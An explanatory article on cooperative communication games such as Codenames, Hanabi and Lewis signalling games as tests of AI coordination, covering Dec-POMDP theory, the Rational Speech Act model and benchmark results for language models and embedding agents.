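# Cooperative communication games as tests of AI: what Hanabi, Codenames and similar games measure

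## What is a cooperative communication game, and why use one as a test?

In a cooperative communication game, players who know different things win or lose together, and the rules let them tell each other only a little. Codenames, a word game, and Hanabi, a card game, are well-known examples. Researchers use these games to test whether AI agents can cooperate and understand a partner.

One turn of Codenames shows how such a game works. Twenty-five words are laid out in a grid. The clue-giver has a map showing which words belong to the team, but the guesser sees only the words. The clue-giver may say only one word and the number of words on the grid that it covers. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) describes a game in which two copies of OpenAI's o1-preview played the two roles. (This model, from September 2024, was an early reasoning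 model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.) On the first turn the clue-giver offered "Hogwarts, 3". The grid included words such as POOL, LEMON, EMBASSY and PARACHUTE, and the guesser correctly picked SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. Hogwarts is the school of magic in the Harry Potter novels and a lion is the emblem of one of its houses, so anyone who knows the books can follow the clue. If the guesser had picked the one word marked on the map as the "assassin", the team would have lost immediately.

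That turn has the four features of a cooperative communication game. Some knowledge is private, in this case the map. The players share a goal, because the team wins or loses together. Communication is limited to a word and a number. And the game produces a score, such as the number of turns a team needs to find all its words, so an experimenter can measure how well two players did without judging the quality of their conversation.

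Researchers call a game common-payoff when all members of a team receive the same reward, so none gains by misleading another. A game has partial information when each player sees only part of the situation. The common payoff is useful for testing because it rules out conflicting goals as a cause of failure. Two negotiators may fail to agree because they want different things, but when two Codenames partners fail, the cause is weak play, bad luck or a misunderstanding.

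### The formal frame

Researchers usually describe these games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. The definition comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, though other researchers cite it under its original date of 2000). At each step the game is in a state s, which the m players may not fully see. Each player i receives an observation oᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ. Together, the actions determine the next state, partly by chance, and earn the team a reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ). A player's strategy, or local policy, is a rule that turns the history of that player's own observations into an action. The team seeks the combination of local policies that maximises the expected total reward over the game.

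This definition represents the shared goal as a single reward function R for all players, and private knowledge as local policies that each depend only on one player's observations. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds the restricted channel by separating messages from other actions. In its model, a message changes what teammates believe but not the state of the world, and sending it may reduce the team's reward. At each step, the players observe, send messages, revise their beliefs and act, in that order.

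In Codenames, the state is the map together with the words still in play. The clue-giver observes all of it, the clue is the message, and touching a word is the action. Hanabi spreads knowledge more evenly, because players see every hand except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), the paper that proposed the game as a goal for AI research, points out that the players jointly observe the full state. In Hanabi, an action can also serve as a message, because playing or discarding a card gives the others information.

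### Why the channel has to be narrow

Pynadath and Tambe proved that if the rules let players say everything they know without penalty, a team can do no better than to have every member report every observation truthfully. A team that shares everything can work out what each member would have known under any other way of communicating, including silence or lies, and act as it would have acted then, so it can score at least as well. But once every player has the same information, the game is effectively a single-player puzzle.

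Limits on communication make joint planning much harder to compute. Bernstein and colleagues showed that finding the best joint policy for two or more players with partial information is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means that no algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in its size, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Pynadath and Tambe found that when players can send messages without penalty, the problem is only as hard as planning by one agent under uncertainty. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that if each message carries a penalty, working out in advance when to speak is as hard as the general problem with no communication. Hanabi has something like this penalty, since every hint uses up a token from a limited supply.

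These are worst-case results about a planner who computes the whole team's strategy beforehand, and they do not measure how hard a particular game of Codenames is. They do show that the difficulty comes from differences in what the players know, which free talk would remove. If the clue-giver in Codenames could read the map aloud, the guesser would only have to touch the right words. In Hanabi, free talk would leave a puzzle about what order to play the cards in, but the game would no longer test communication.

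### Lewis's signalling game

The smallest game with all four ingredients comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, retold in the NetLogo Models Library's *Signaling Game*, Paul Revere and the custodian of the Old North church agree during the American Revolution that one lantern in the steeple means the British troops are coming by land and two means they are coming by sea. The opposite arrangement would have worked just as well, as long as both men had it in mind.

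*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the general form of the game. In a version with two states, two signals and two acts, chance picks a state, and only the clue-giver sees it. The clue-giver sends a signal that has no meaning of its own. The guesser sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act. Both players get 1 if the guesser picks it and 0 otherwise.

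Code A pairs state 1 with signal 1 and state 2 with signal 2, and code B reverses the pairing. Two players succeed every time if they use the same code and fail every time if they use different codes, because the guesser then takes each signal to mean the wrong state. If two strangers each pick a code by tossing a coin, they match half the time, so their expected score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A guesser who ignores the signal and always performs the same act also averages ½ when the two states are equally likely. So a code that the players haven't agreed on is, on average, no better than sending no signal, although any given pair will either always succeed or always fail. A match becomes less likely as the game grows. With three states, three signals and three acts, there are six perfect codes, so two strangers who choose at random pick the same one only one time in six.

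Experience can help the strangers, but studying the payoffs more closely cannot, because A and B are exactly symmetrical. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes a simulation with two objects and two words, in which the speaker chooses the first word at random and the listener updates a belief about what the speaker's words mean. The simulated partners converged on an accurate code. Success is not certain in every version of the game, however. In models reviewed by Skyrms, successful strategies spread through a population, and when two states are equally likely, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. If one state is much more likely than the other, some populations settle into a pattern where guessers ignore the signals and always do what suits the more likely state.

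Lewis used games of this kind to define convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. His full definition has five conditions. Everyone follows some regularity in behaviour, expects the others to follow it, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone prefers that all follow it, as long as at least all but one do. There is also an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer to follow if at least all but one followed that instead. These conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know, and so on.

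AI researchers tend to use a looser definition, in which a convention is one of several equally workable ways to act or signal, and it works because all the partners follow it. Tyler Burge gave a philosophical defence of this looser sense in 1975, when he objected to Lewis that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Two copies of one program can be in much the same position, because they share a code and may never encounter an alternative.

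### Copies and strangers

This is why it matters so much who the partner is. In self-play, copies of one agent make up the team. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, ran most of their Hanabi tests this way, with a separate instance of the same language model in every seat. In cross-play, the members of the team come from different developers or different training runs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of agents i and j as the average over both ways of seating them:

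J(i, j) = ½ [ J(i in seat 1, j in seat 2) + J(j in seat 1, i in seat 2) ]

In Lewis's game, an agent that always uses code A scores a perfect 1 in self-play, and so does an agent that always uses code B. The two score 0 in cross-play because their codes don't match, and self-play results alone would not reveal this incompatibility.

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Hayler and colleagues study a stricter version, zero-shot coordination, in which independently built agents first play together in the test. Their designers may agree in advance on general principles of play, but not on a strategy for the particular game.

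One of their test games adds safer options to Lewis's game. The clue-giver, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off, with no penalty. She can also remove a wall so that the guesser, Bob, sees the animal himself, which takes 5 points from the team, or end the game for a certain 1 point. The team gains 10 points if Bob names the right animal and loses 10 if he names the wrong one. He can also decline to guess, for 0.5 points. If Alice and Bob have no agreed code for the light, a guess based on it is right half the time, so the expected score is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so it is Alice's best choice.

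In one recorded failure, Alice was Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Bob was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both since superseded. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better than the other, then chose "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean the dog and wrote that this was the natural convention. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 on average. Not all newer models do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

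Alice needed a realistic idea of how Bob would interpret the light. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the underlying ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to act on it. Hayler and colleagues consider weak theory of mind one likely cause of the failures, but their experiment cannot distinguish it from a simpler cause, which is that the models failed to detect that no shared code existed.

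Most games used in practice are easier for strangers than this one, because the players already share a language. *Hogwarts*, for example, meant something before the game began. In a reference game, the clue-giver must get the guesser to pick out one object from several. *Reasoning in Reference Games* describes this as a signalling game whose signals already have a conventional meaning. The guesser's task is then pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker meant from what they said and what they could have said instead. The players still have some arbitrary choices to make. A Hanabi hint may state only that a card is red, and the partners decide whether it also means "play this card now".

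### Games as tests

These games are one tool of cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can achieve joint gains with one another and with people, and how they might help people cooperate with each other. Much of the field concerns parties whose interests partly conflict, but common-payoff games exclude such conflict by design.

The reasons for using games are mostly practical. Older tests of theory of mind gave a language model a short story about a character with a mistaken belief and asked what the character would do. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a paper by the organisers and entrants of a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reports that models pass the standard versions of these tests but fail slightly altered ones. In a game, the agent has to act on its view of a partner over many turns while the partner does the same. Games also have fixed rules, clear outcomes and a measure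 of success, and they are easy to repeat. The competition produced 29,571 matches across four games, and Ramesh and colleagues could use the same random seeds for every model they compared.

The games differ in ways that affect what a score can show.

| Game | What is hidden, and from whom | What a player may say | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Each player's own cards, from that player | The colour or the number of cards in another player's hand, using a limited supply of hints | None |
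| Codenames | Which words belong to the team, from the guesser | One word and one number per turn | A rival team on the same grid; some AI tests leave it out |
| Taboo | The target word, from the guesser | Anything except the target and a list of forbidden words | A rival team that takes its own turns and watches for forbidden words |
| Decrypto | A three-digit code, from the guesser; four numbered keywords, from the rival team | One clue for each digit, hinting at the keyword with that number | A rival team that hears the clues and tries to work out the code |
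| Tangram description | Which abstract figure is the target, or the order of a set of figures, from the guesser | Any words, but no pointing or showing | None |

Tangram description, unlike the other games, lets the players talk as much as they like. The difficulty is that the figures have no agreed names, so the partners have to find some. Decrypto is the only one of the five games in which a clue must be clear to a teammate who knows the keywords but obscure to a rival who is listening, so a clue that is too easy can lose the game. In Codenames the rival team gains mainly when a guesser mistakenly touches one of its words, but its presence still changes how much risk is sensible. Stephenson and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), which gave bold clues, did poorly when a team played alone and an assassin hit counted as 25 turns, but did well in a race against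 another team.

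## How does a good clue work?

A good clue fits the target well and the other possibilities badly. *Contextual Flexibility Guides Communication in a Cooperative Language Game* (Kumar, Garg and Hawkins, 2021) studied Connector, a simplified version of Codenames in which the clue-giver must lead a partner to two words on a board of 20. When the targets were "lion" and "tiger", the most common clue was "cat". The clue "dangerous" would also have fitted both targets, but it would have fitted "snake", another word on the board, as well.

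A clue's fit is how well it describes the target, and its discrimination is how well it separates the target from the alternatives. Often one clue is best on both. When no clue is, the clue-giver has to give up some of one for the other, and an experimenter can see which they favour.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The best-known mathematical account of this choice is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced it to explain how people pick out objects with single words. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviewed its extensions. The model has three layers: a literal guesser, a clue-giver who anticipates the literal guesser, and a guesser who anticipates that clue-giver.

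Suppose the board holds three words, "whale", "shark" and "piano", and the target is "whale". The clue-giver can say only "sea" or "mammal". On an invented scale of fit from 0 to 1, "sea" scores 0.9 for "whale", 0.9 for "shark" and 0 for "piano", while "mammal" scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05.

**The literal guesser** considers only how well the clue fits each word. Write f(c, t) for the fit between clue c and possible target t. If all the words are equally likely beforehand, the literal guesser picks t with probability

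L₀(t | c) = f(c, t) / Σ f(c, t′)

where the sum runs over every word t′ on the board. After "sea", the chance of picking "whale" is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) = 50%. After "mammal" it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 80%. The clue that describes a whale less well is the better one to give this guesser, because it fits little else on the board.

In the original model, a word is either true or false of an object, so every fit is 1 or 0. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) point out in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that the formulas work equally well with values in between. Modeling word games requires such values, because "sea" is neither true nor false of a whale.

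**The clue-giver** prefers clues that make the literal guesser confident of the target:

S₁(c | t) ∝ exp( α [ ln L₀(t | c) − cost(c) ] )

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with the results scaled so that the probabilities of all the available clues add up to 1. The cost of a clue is the effort of producing it, which may be higher for a long or rare word. The number α sets how strongly the clue-giver favours the best clue. With α = 1 and no costs, the clue-giver chooses clues in proportion to the literal guesser's chance of success. For "whale", the clue-giver then says "sea" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 38% and "mammal" with probability 62%. With α = 4, the probability of "mammal" rises to 87%. If all clues have the same cost, α affects how often the clue-giver picks the best clue, but not which clue is best.

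**The reasoning guesser** works backwards from the clue to the target that would have led the clue-giver to say it:

L₁(t | c) ∝ P(t) × S₁(c | t)

P(t) is the probability of each target before the clue. A clue-giver whose target is "shark" says "sea" 79% of the time, because "mammal" would be a poor clue for a shark. One whose target is "whale" says "sea" only 38% of the time, because "mammal" would be more helpful. A guesser who hears "sea" and thought all the words equally likely beforehand should therefore guess "shark", which has probability 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.38) = 67%.

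| Step | Clue | Whale | Shark | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | "sea" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| | "mammal" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Literal guesser's chance of picking each word | "sea" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| | "mammal" | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Clue-giver's chance of saying the clue for each word | "sea" | 38% | 79% | 0% |
| | "mammal" | 62% | 21% | 100% |
| Reasoning guesser's chance of picking each word | "sea" | 33% | 67% | 0% |
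| | "mammal" | 34% | 12% | 55% |

In the last row, the reasoning guesser hears "mammal" and most often picks "piano". This looks absurd, but it happens because there are only two clues, and a clue-giver with "piano" as the target has nothing else to say. If we add a third clue, "keys", that fits the three words 0, 0 and 0.9, a clue-giver who means the piano will nearly always say that instead. The guesser then takes "mammal" to mean "whale" with probability 69%, even though the board and the clue are the same, because the clue-giver could have said "keys".

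Even with two clues, the extra reasoning improves the guesser's accuracy on average. If each word is equally likely to be the target and the clue-giver follows the formula, the reasoning guesser is right 48% of the time and the literal guesser 39%. But all of the gain comes from "shark" and "piano". When the target is "whale", the extra reasoning lowers the guesser's success rate from 68% to 33%. And if the clue-giver does not choose clues as the formula assumes, the guesser's reasoning is based on a wrong model of its partner.

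The model extends to games with more listeners. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses it to describe Decrypto, where a rival also hears the clue.

### Do people give and interpret clues this way?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group of participants bet on which word a clue-giver would use for a given object. Another bet on which object a word referred to. A third group made the same bet as the second, but with a word they didn't know. Their bets showed how much each object stood out, and the researchers used them as P(t). The model's clue-giver favours the word that applies to the fewest objects. For the blue circle, "circle" is twice as likely as "blue", so a guesser who hears "blue" and has no prior preference should assign a probability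 of 60% to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for clue-givers and 0.99 for guessers.

The figure for guessers is weaker evidence than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the design in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* and found that in about a third of the trials the word applied to only one object, so no reasoning was necessary. In about 40%, reasoning could not settle the answer. Thinking about the clue-giver would single out one object in only about 17%. In three new experiments, the RSA model predicted guessers' choices no better than a model of a literal guesser with the same prior preferences. Clue-givers did choose informative words, but guessers rarely took this into account.

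The full model does less well with word associations. In *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018) had people play a version of Codenames with a fixed menu of adjectives as clues and pairs of nouns as targets. In their last experiment, they picked boards on which simple association and RSA-style reasoning predicted different answers. A model based on association strength matched the guessers' most common choice 74% of the time, compared with 47% to 55% for the reasoning models and 33% expected by chance. For clue-givers, the figures were 65% for the association model and 48% to 50% for the reasoning models.

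The failures resembled "mammal" and "piano". On one board, the clue "dying" fit "history" and "performance" best. But "violent" fit that pair even better, so the reasoning model matched "dying" with a different pair, "wedding" and "performance", based on a difference too small for people to notice. Shen and colleagues chose boards where such reversals were common, and their participants spent only 20 to 30 seconds on each question. The experiment therefore shows that people don't reach the model's stranger conclusions, but they may still reason about a partner in easier cases.

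In Connector, where clue-givers could say any single word, the results were mixed. Kumar and colleagues fitted a model that balances closeness to the two targets against distance from the other words on the board. It predicted clues best with a weight of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 on the targets. An RSA clue-giver did slightly better than this model when the researchers used a database of human word associations to measure how well clues fit words. Of the clues people gave, 21% were among the RSA model's top five predictions, compared with 16% for a model that ignored the other words. For guessers, adding the reasoning step improved one measure of accuracy and worsened another.

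Partners can also do well simply because the same words remind them of the same things. Xu and Kemp (2010), in *Inference and communication in the game of Password*, studied a television game in which players convey a secret word through one-word clues. A target may bring a clue to mind more readily than the clue brings back the target. According to Shen and colleagues, Xu and Kemp found that a similar mixture of the two directions of association explained both players' choices.

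There is better evidence that clue-givers consider the alternatives than that guessers reason about the clue-giver. An AI guesser that takes clues literally may therefore play much as people do.

### A test with exact reference points

In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) asked whether language models choose clues for fit, for discrimination or for neither. The task comes from the board game Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, in which only one player knows which weapon card and evidence card belong to the murder. That player can communicate only by marking options on tiles, and the options were not written for those particular cards.

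Huynh's version has two lists of ten objects. The target is one object from each list, so there are 100 possible pairs. The clue-giver sends one description from a short menu. The "size" menu, for instance, has six descriptions, from "about the size of a grain of sand" to "about the size of an aircraft carrier". Huynh used human ratings of the objects to compute how well each description fits each object. The fit is 1 if the object's rating falls within the description's range, and it shrinks exponentially as the rating moves away from that range. A pair gets the fit of its worse-fitting member.

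There are few enough pairs and descriptions to calculate the literal guesser's probabilities exactly. A model can then be compared with three reference players. The first always sends the best-fitting description, the second sends the description that gives the literal guesser the best chance of finding the pair, and the third picks a description at random.

One target pair was a grapefruit and a faucet. "About the size of a football" fits the pair perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but it also covers 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study's pool. "About the size of a chicken egg" scores 0.58, but it gives the guesser a better chance because it covers fewer objects, 231. The best-fitting and best-discriminating descriptions differed in only about 38% of the problems generated for size and under 4% of those about whether objects are man-made. The main analysis used 125 size problems in which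 they differed.

Huynh tested seven language models: four sizes of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions, two Qwen3 models without that training, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Huynh read off the probability that each model gave to each description, instead of asking it to write an answer. Raw probabilities also depend on factors unrelated to the task, such as the length of a phrase, so Huynh scored the choices under three rules. Seven models and three rules make 21 combinations, or cells.

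Huynh showed models the same problem with the menu in two different orders. In all 21 cells, the model's choice depended on the problem, because it repeated that choice more often than its general preference for certain descriptions would explain. Researchers often take this kind of consistency as a sign that a model is doing the task.

Huynh scored each choice by the chance it gave the literal guesser of picking the target, scaled from 0 for the worst description on the menu to 1 for the best. A reference player that chose at random averaged 0.459, and one that always sent the best-fitting description averaged 0.691. The 21 cells ranged from 0.463 to 0.670, so none did as well as always sending the best-fitting description. Eight could not be distinguished from random choice, including all six from models without instruction training. Five cells chose descriptions that fitted the target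 worse than random ones did. Consistency was a poor guide to performance, since its correlation with distance from random choice was only 0.30.

A player can respond reliably to a problem and still do no better than chance. Suppose a clue-giver looks only at the first letter of each target word and has a favourite description for every letter. Its choices would depend on the problem and stay the same when the menu was shuffled, but the guesser would learn nothing useful about size from them. Huynh does not know what the models were responding to.

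A simple program that did not reason about the guesser averaged 0.640, higher than most of the cells. It sent the description closest to the target according to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. Adding an RSA step to two other sources of word associations lowered their scores, from 0.593 to 0.510 and from 0.651 to 0.472. So reasoning about a partner did not make up for poor estimates of fit, although the second drop is hard to interpret because the versions with and without the step covered different numbers of problems.

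The study has considerable limits. It is the work of one independent researcher, Huynh, who settled the task and scoring rules before running the models but describes all the measurements as made after the fact. The largest model, which also performed best, has 8 billion parameters. That is small by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how well leading systems would do. Only the size menu produced reliable responses to the items. With 125 problems, a result that could not be told apart from random may still differ from it. Huynh has not yet collected human data, so nobody knows whether people would come closer to either strategy. The best-discriminating description is best only for a literal guesser, and a clue-giver expecting a more sophisticated partner might have good reason to send something else.

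These limits matter less for the finding about consistency, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can be consistent without doing the task well.

### Why Codenames has no such reference

In Codenames the clue-giver can say almost any word, which rules out an exact reference. A full grid of 25 words contains 2,300 possible sets of three, which a computer can easily list. Given a fit value for each set, a researcher could calculate a literal guesser's chance of picking SCHOOL, SPELL and LION from "Hogwarts, 3", a clue in the game between two copies of o1-preview. But measuring how close "Hogwarts" came to the best possible clue would mean repeating the calculation for everything else the clue-giver could have said, and no complete list exists. Random choice is also poorly defined, because a word drawn from the whole dictionary would set a much lower floor than one drawn from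 words related to the grid. The reasoning guesser is equally hard to define, because a single extra clue can change its interpretation, as "keys" showed.

Obtaining the fit values is a second difficulty. Huynh could use human ratings of size, but nobody has rated every possible clue against every word in Codenames, so fit has to be estimated, and different methods disagree. For the targets "heart" and "phone", Shen and colleagues found that counts of neighbouring words favoured the clue "empty", a database of common-sense relations favoured "rough", and word embeddings favoured "insane". Most people chose "empty".

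Researchers therefore approximate the list of alternatives. Kumar and colleagues limited their models to 12,218 words, while a newer method has a language model suggest the alternatives. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) found that language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judging their more theoretical properties.

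*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) applies the same idea to Wavelength, a game in which the clue-giver must convey a number on a scale between two opposites. For 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person's clue was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. A language model gave better clues when it generated several candidates and an RSA calculation chose among them than when it answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The calculation did not significantly improve guessing. The study still had no correct answer to grade a clue against, so the only sound measure was how well people guessed from it. Collecting those guesses is expensive, and they don't show whether a better clue existed.

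A closed menu avoids these problems, but it removes the need to think of a clue, which is much of what makes Codenames hard. No experimenter would have listed "Hogwarts" as an option for SCHOOL, SPELL and LION, and thinking of it was most of the achievement. People often struggle to think of good clues. For the unrelated targets "communicate" and "cooking", clue-givers in Connector offered words such as "food", which suits only one of them. A menu also forces players to send the least bad option when all are poor, whereas a Codenames clue-giver can keep looking for a better word or try to cover fewer targets. Codenames scores reflect both this search and the final choice, but they only show how players compare with one another, not how close their clues are to the best possible one.

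## How well do language models play Codenames and Taboo?

In the full game of Codenames, two teams try to uncover their words on a shared grid of 25. A map assigns nine words to the team that goes first, eight to the other team and seven to neither, and the last word is the assassin. Each clue is one word and a number, and the word may not derive from any word on the grid. The guesser guesses by touching words one at a time. After a correct guess, the guesser may stop or guess again, up to a total of one more than the clue's number. A wrong guess ends the turn, and if the word belongs to the other team, it counts for them. The first team to have all its words uncovered wins, unless a guesser touches the assassin first, which ends the game.

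In Taboo, the clue-giver describes the target without using the forbidden words on the card, and can try another description after a wrong guess.

Winning at Codenames takes at least five abilities. The clue-giver needs association, which means finding a word that goes with several targets, and discrimination, which means avoiding words that also fit the wrong answers. Both players have to judge risk, the clue-giver in choosing the number and the guesser in deciding when to stop. They also have to follow the rules and predict how the other will connect words. A win rate combines these abilities, so the most informative experiments change one and hold the others constant. Discrimination and risk matter less in Taboo because it has no grid of wrong answers, while rule-following matters more.

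### Agents built on word embeddings

The first Codenames programs came out of a competition that Kim and colleagues described in 2019. These programs used word embeddings to measure how close words are to one another. The clue-giver looks for a word that is close to several targets and far from the other words on the grid. The guesser picks the remaining words closest to the clue.

If both players use the same embedding, the guesser ranks the words exactly as the clue-giver does, so the clue-giver can predict which words a clue will lead the guesser to pick. Stephenson and colleagues later measured how much this helps. They had one team play alone and counted the turns it needed to find its nine words, counting an assassin hit as 25 turns. Two copies of an agent built on GloVe, a widely used embedding, needed 5.2 turns on average and picked no wrong words in 100 games. Two copies of an agent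 built on Word2Vec, another embedding, needed 6.8 turns and also made no mistakes. When a Word2Vec clue-giver played with a GloVe guesser, the average rose to 12.4 turns, and 22% of games ended with the guesser picking the assassin. With the roles swapped, the average was 12.2 turns, and 24% of games ended that way.

A third agent joined the two embeddings end to end. It averaged less than 6 turns with a GloVe partner, whether it gave clues or guessed, but more than 10 with a Word2Vec partner, presumably because the GloVe values had more influence on the distances it calculated between words. The agents did well to the extent that they measured these distances in the same way, so an agent's perfect record with a copy of itself revealed little about the quality of its clues. Some clues were very odd. One agent offered "Perry, 2" for MEXICO and BERRY, and another offered "Deer, 3" for BUCK,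 BEAR and ROBIN.

Later researchers tried to make the clues work for more partners. Stephenson and colleagues describe a 2020 agent based on GPT-2, an early language model, that did at least as well as the embedding agents. They also describe a 2021 project that aimed for clues people could interpret. In 2024 Archibald and colleagues built one agent that changes how it chooses clues according to its teammate's guesses, and another that adds random noise to its clue-giving to suit a wider range of partners.

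### Language models as partners

In the 2025 journal version of their study, Stephenson and colleagues tested nine language models released between mid-2024 and January 2025. Each pairing played 100 games alone, on the same 100 boards. These models are now old, so their scores don't show how well the best current models can play.

| Clue-giver and guesser | Average score (lower is better) | Games lost to the assassin | Turns per win | Average number in a clue |
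|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, two copies | 8.4 | 13% | 5.9 | 1.95 |
| o3-mini, two copies | 9.7 | 19% | 6.1 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, two copies | 10.2 | 8% | 8.9 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, two copies | 10.4 | 14% | 8.0 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o, two copies | 10.6 | 16% | 7.8 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two copies | 10.6 | 16% | 7.9 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two copies | 11.0 | 22% | 7.1 | 2.02 |
| o1-mini, two copies | 11.1 | 24% | 6.7 | 2.09 |
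| DeepSeek-R1, two copies | 11.2 | 25% | 6.7 | 2.95 |
| GloVe, two copies | 5.2 | 0% | 5.2 | 1.72 |
| Word2Vec with GloVe | 12.4 | 22% | 8.8 | 1.53 |

No language model performed nearly as well as two copies of GloVe playing together. But the language models lost little or nothing when they changed partners. Four of them (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) played in every combination. The four teams that paired a model with itself averaged 10.5 and the twelve mixed teams averaged 10.9, a difference that could easily be chance. These models relied on associations common enough for another company's model to follow. Nobody tested them with the embedding agents, which raise an error when a clue is missing from their vocabulary, as "Hogwarts" is for all of them.

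The mixed teams also show that the choice of clue-giver had more effect on how often teams hit the assassin than the choice of guesser. Averaged over the four guessers, teams hit the assassin in 23% of games when Sonnet gave the clues and 11% when Llama did. The averages for different guessers ranged from 13% to 19%.

Clue-givers repeatedly made two mistakes. First, they gave clues that suited one target much better than the rest. GPT-4o gave the clue "Picnic, 2" when its team still needed PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH, and the guesser chose PLATE and then JAM, which was wrong. Second, they overlooked the assassin, as when Llama gave the clue "Spark, 2" although the assassin was BOLT. The two mistakes are especially harmful together, because a guesser who has found the obvious target looks for a second word and may choose the assassin.

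### How much risk to take

A clue with a higher number can win the game sooner, but it also leads the guesser to try words less closely associated with the clue. Across all the language-model pairings, those with higher average clue numbers tended to lose a larger share of games to the assassin, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

The models' ranking depends on how many turns a loss counts for. DeepSeek-R1 won in 6.7 turns on average and Llama in 8.9, but R1 lost three times as many games. Each loss counted as 25 turns, which put R1 behind Llama. If a loss counted as 18 turns or fewer, R1 would rank above Llama on the same games.

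The full game is scored only by wins and losses, so it has no such arbitrary penalty. Stephenson and colleagues had the four models compete under the two-team rules. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and each pair of models played 100 games with each side going first. They concluded that playing somewhat more boldly than the opponent is a good strategy, partly because Sonnet, the boldest of the four, had the best win rate among teams that went first. The complete results give this less support. Against the other three models, over 600 games each, GPT-4o won 56.5%, Sonnet 54.7%, Llama 47.0% and Gemini 41.8%. GPT-4o gave lower clue numbers than Gemini but won far more often. Boldness may help, but the four models differ in too many other ways for these results to show whether it does. The NeurIPS competition described in *MINDGAMES* also used the two-team game.

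The models differed in how much risk they took as guessers. Gemini stopped before reaching the clue's number on 18% of turns when Sonnet gave the clues, but on less than 1% when Llama did. This was sensible, because Sonnet's clues covered more words and some of the links were weak. o1-preview made the optional extra guess on 14% of turns and o1-mini on 16%, though people usually save this guess for a word they missed on an earlier turn. After the clue "Wizard, 1", an o1-preview or o1-mini guesser correctly chose STAFF, then chose HOOD, which belonged to the rival team. HOOD does go with "wizard", but the guesser should have inferred from the "1" that the clue-giver meant only one word, and stopped.

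### Which boards are hard?

In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) varied only the boards. Two copies of a language model played as a team against a simple program, which on most boards uncovers one of its own eight words each turn and never makes a mistake. The language models move first, so they get eight turns before the program finishes, unless they uncover some of its words by accident. They have nine words to find, so they need to average just over one per turn to win.

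There were 13 kinds of board, with ten boards of each kind. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025, won 49% of its games. The table gives win rates for the seven models compared in detail, excluding games that ended because a player broke the rules.

| Kind of board | Average win rate of the seven models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| No assassin | 66% | 50–88% |
| Five assassins | 20% | 10–38% |
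| Words from one category all on the same side | 100% | 100% |
| Words from one category spread over all sides | 16% | 0–29% |
| Rival uncovers no words | 73% | 57–80% |
| Rival uncovers one word per turn | 37% | 11–80% |
| Rival uncovers two words per turn | 3% | 0–22% |
| Rare words | 50% | 30–67% |
| Common words | 34% | 20–50% |
| Words with one meaning | 56% | 22–80% |
| Words with several meanings | 34% | 10–63% |
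| Concrete words | 60% | 40–89% |
| Abstract words | 32% | 0–60% |

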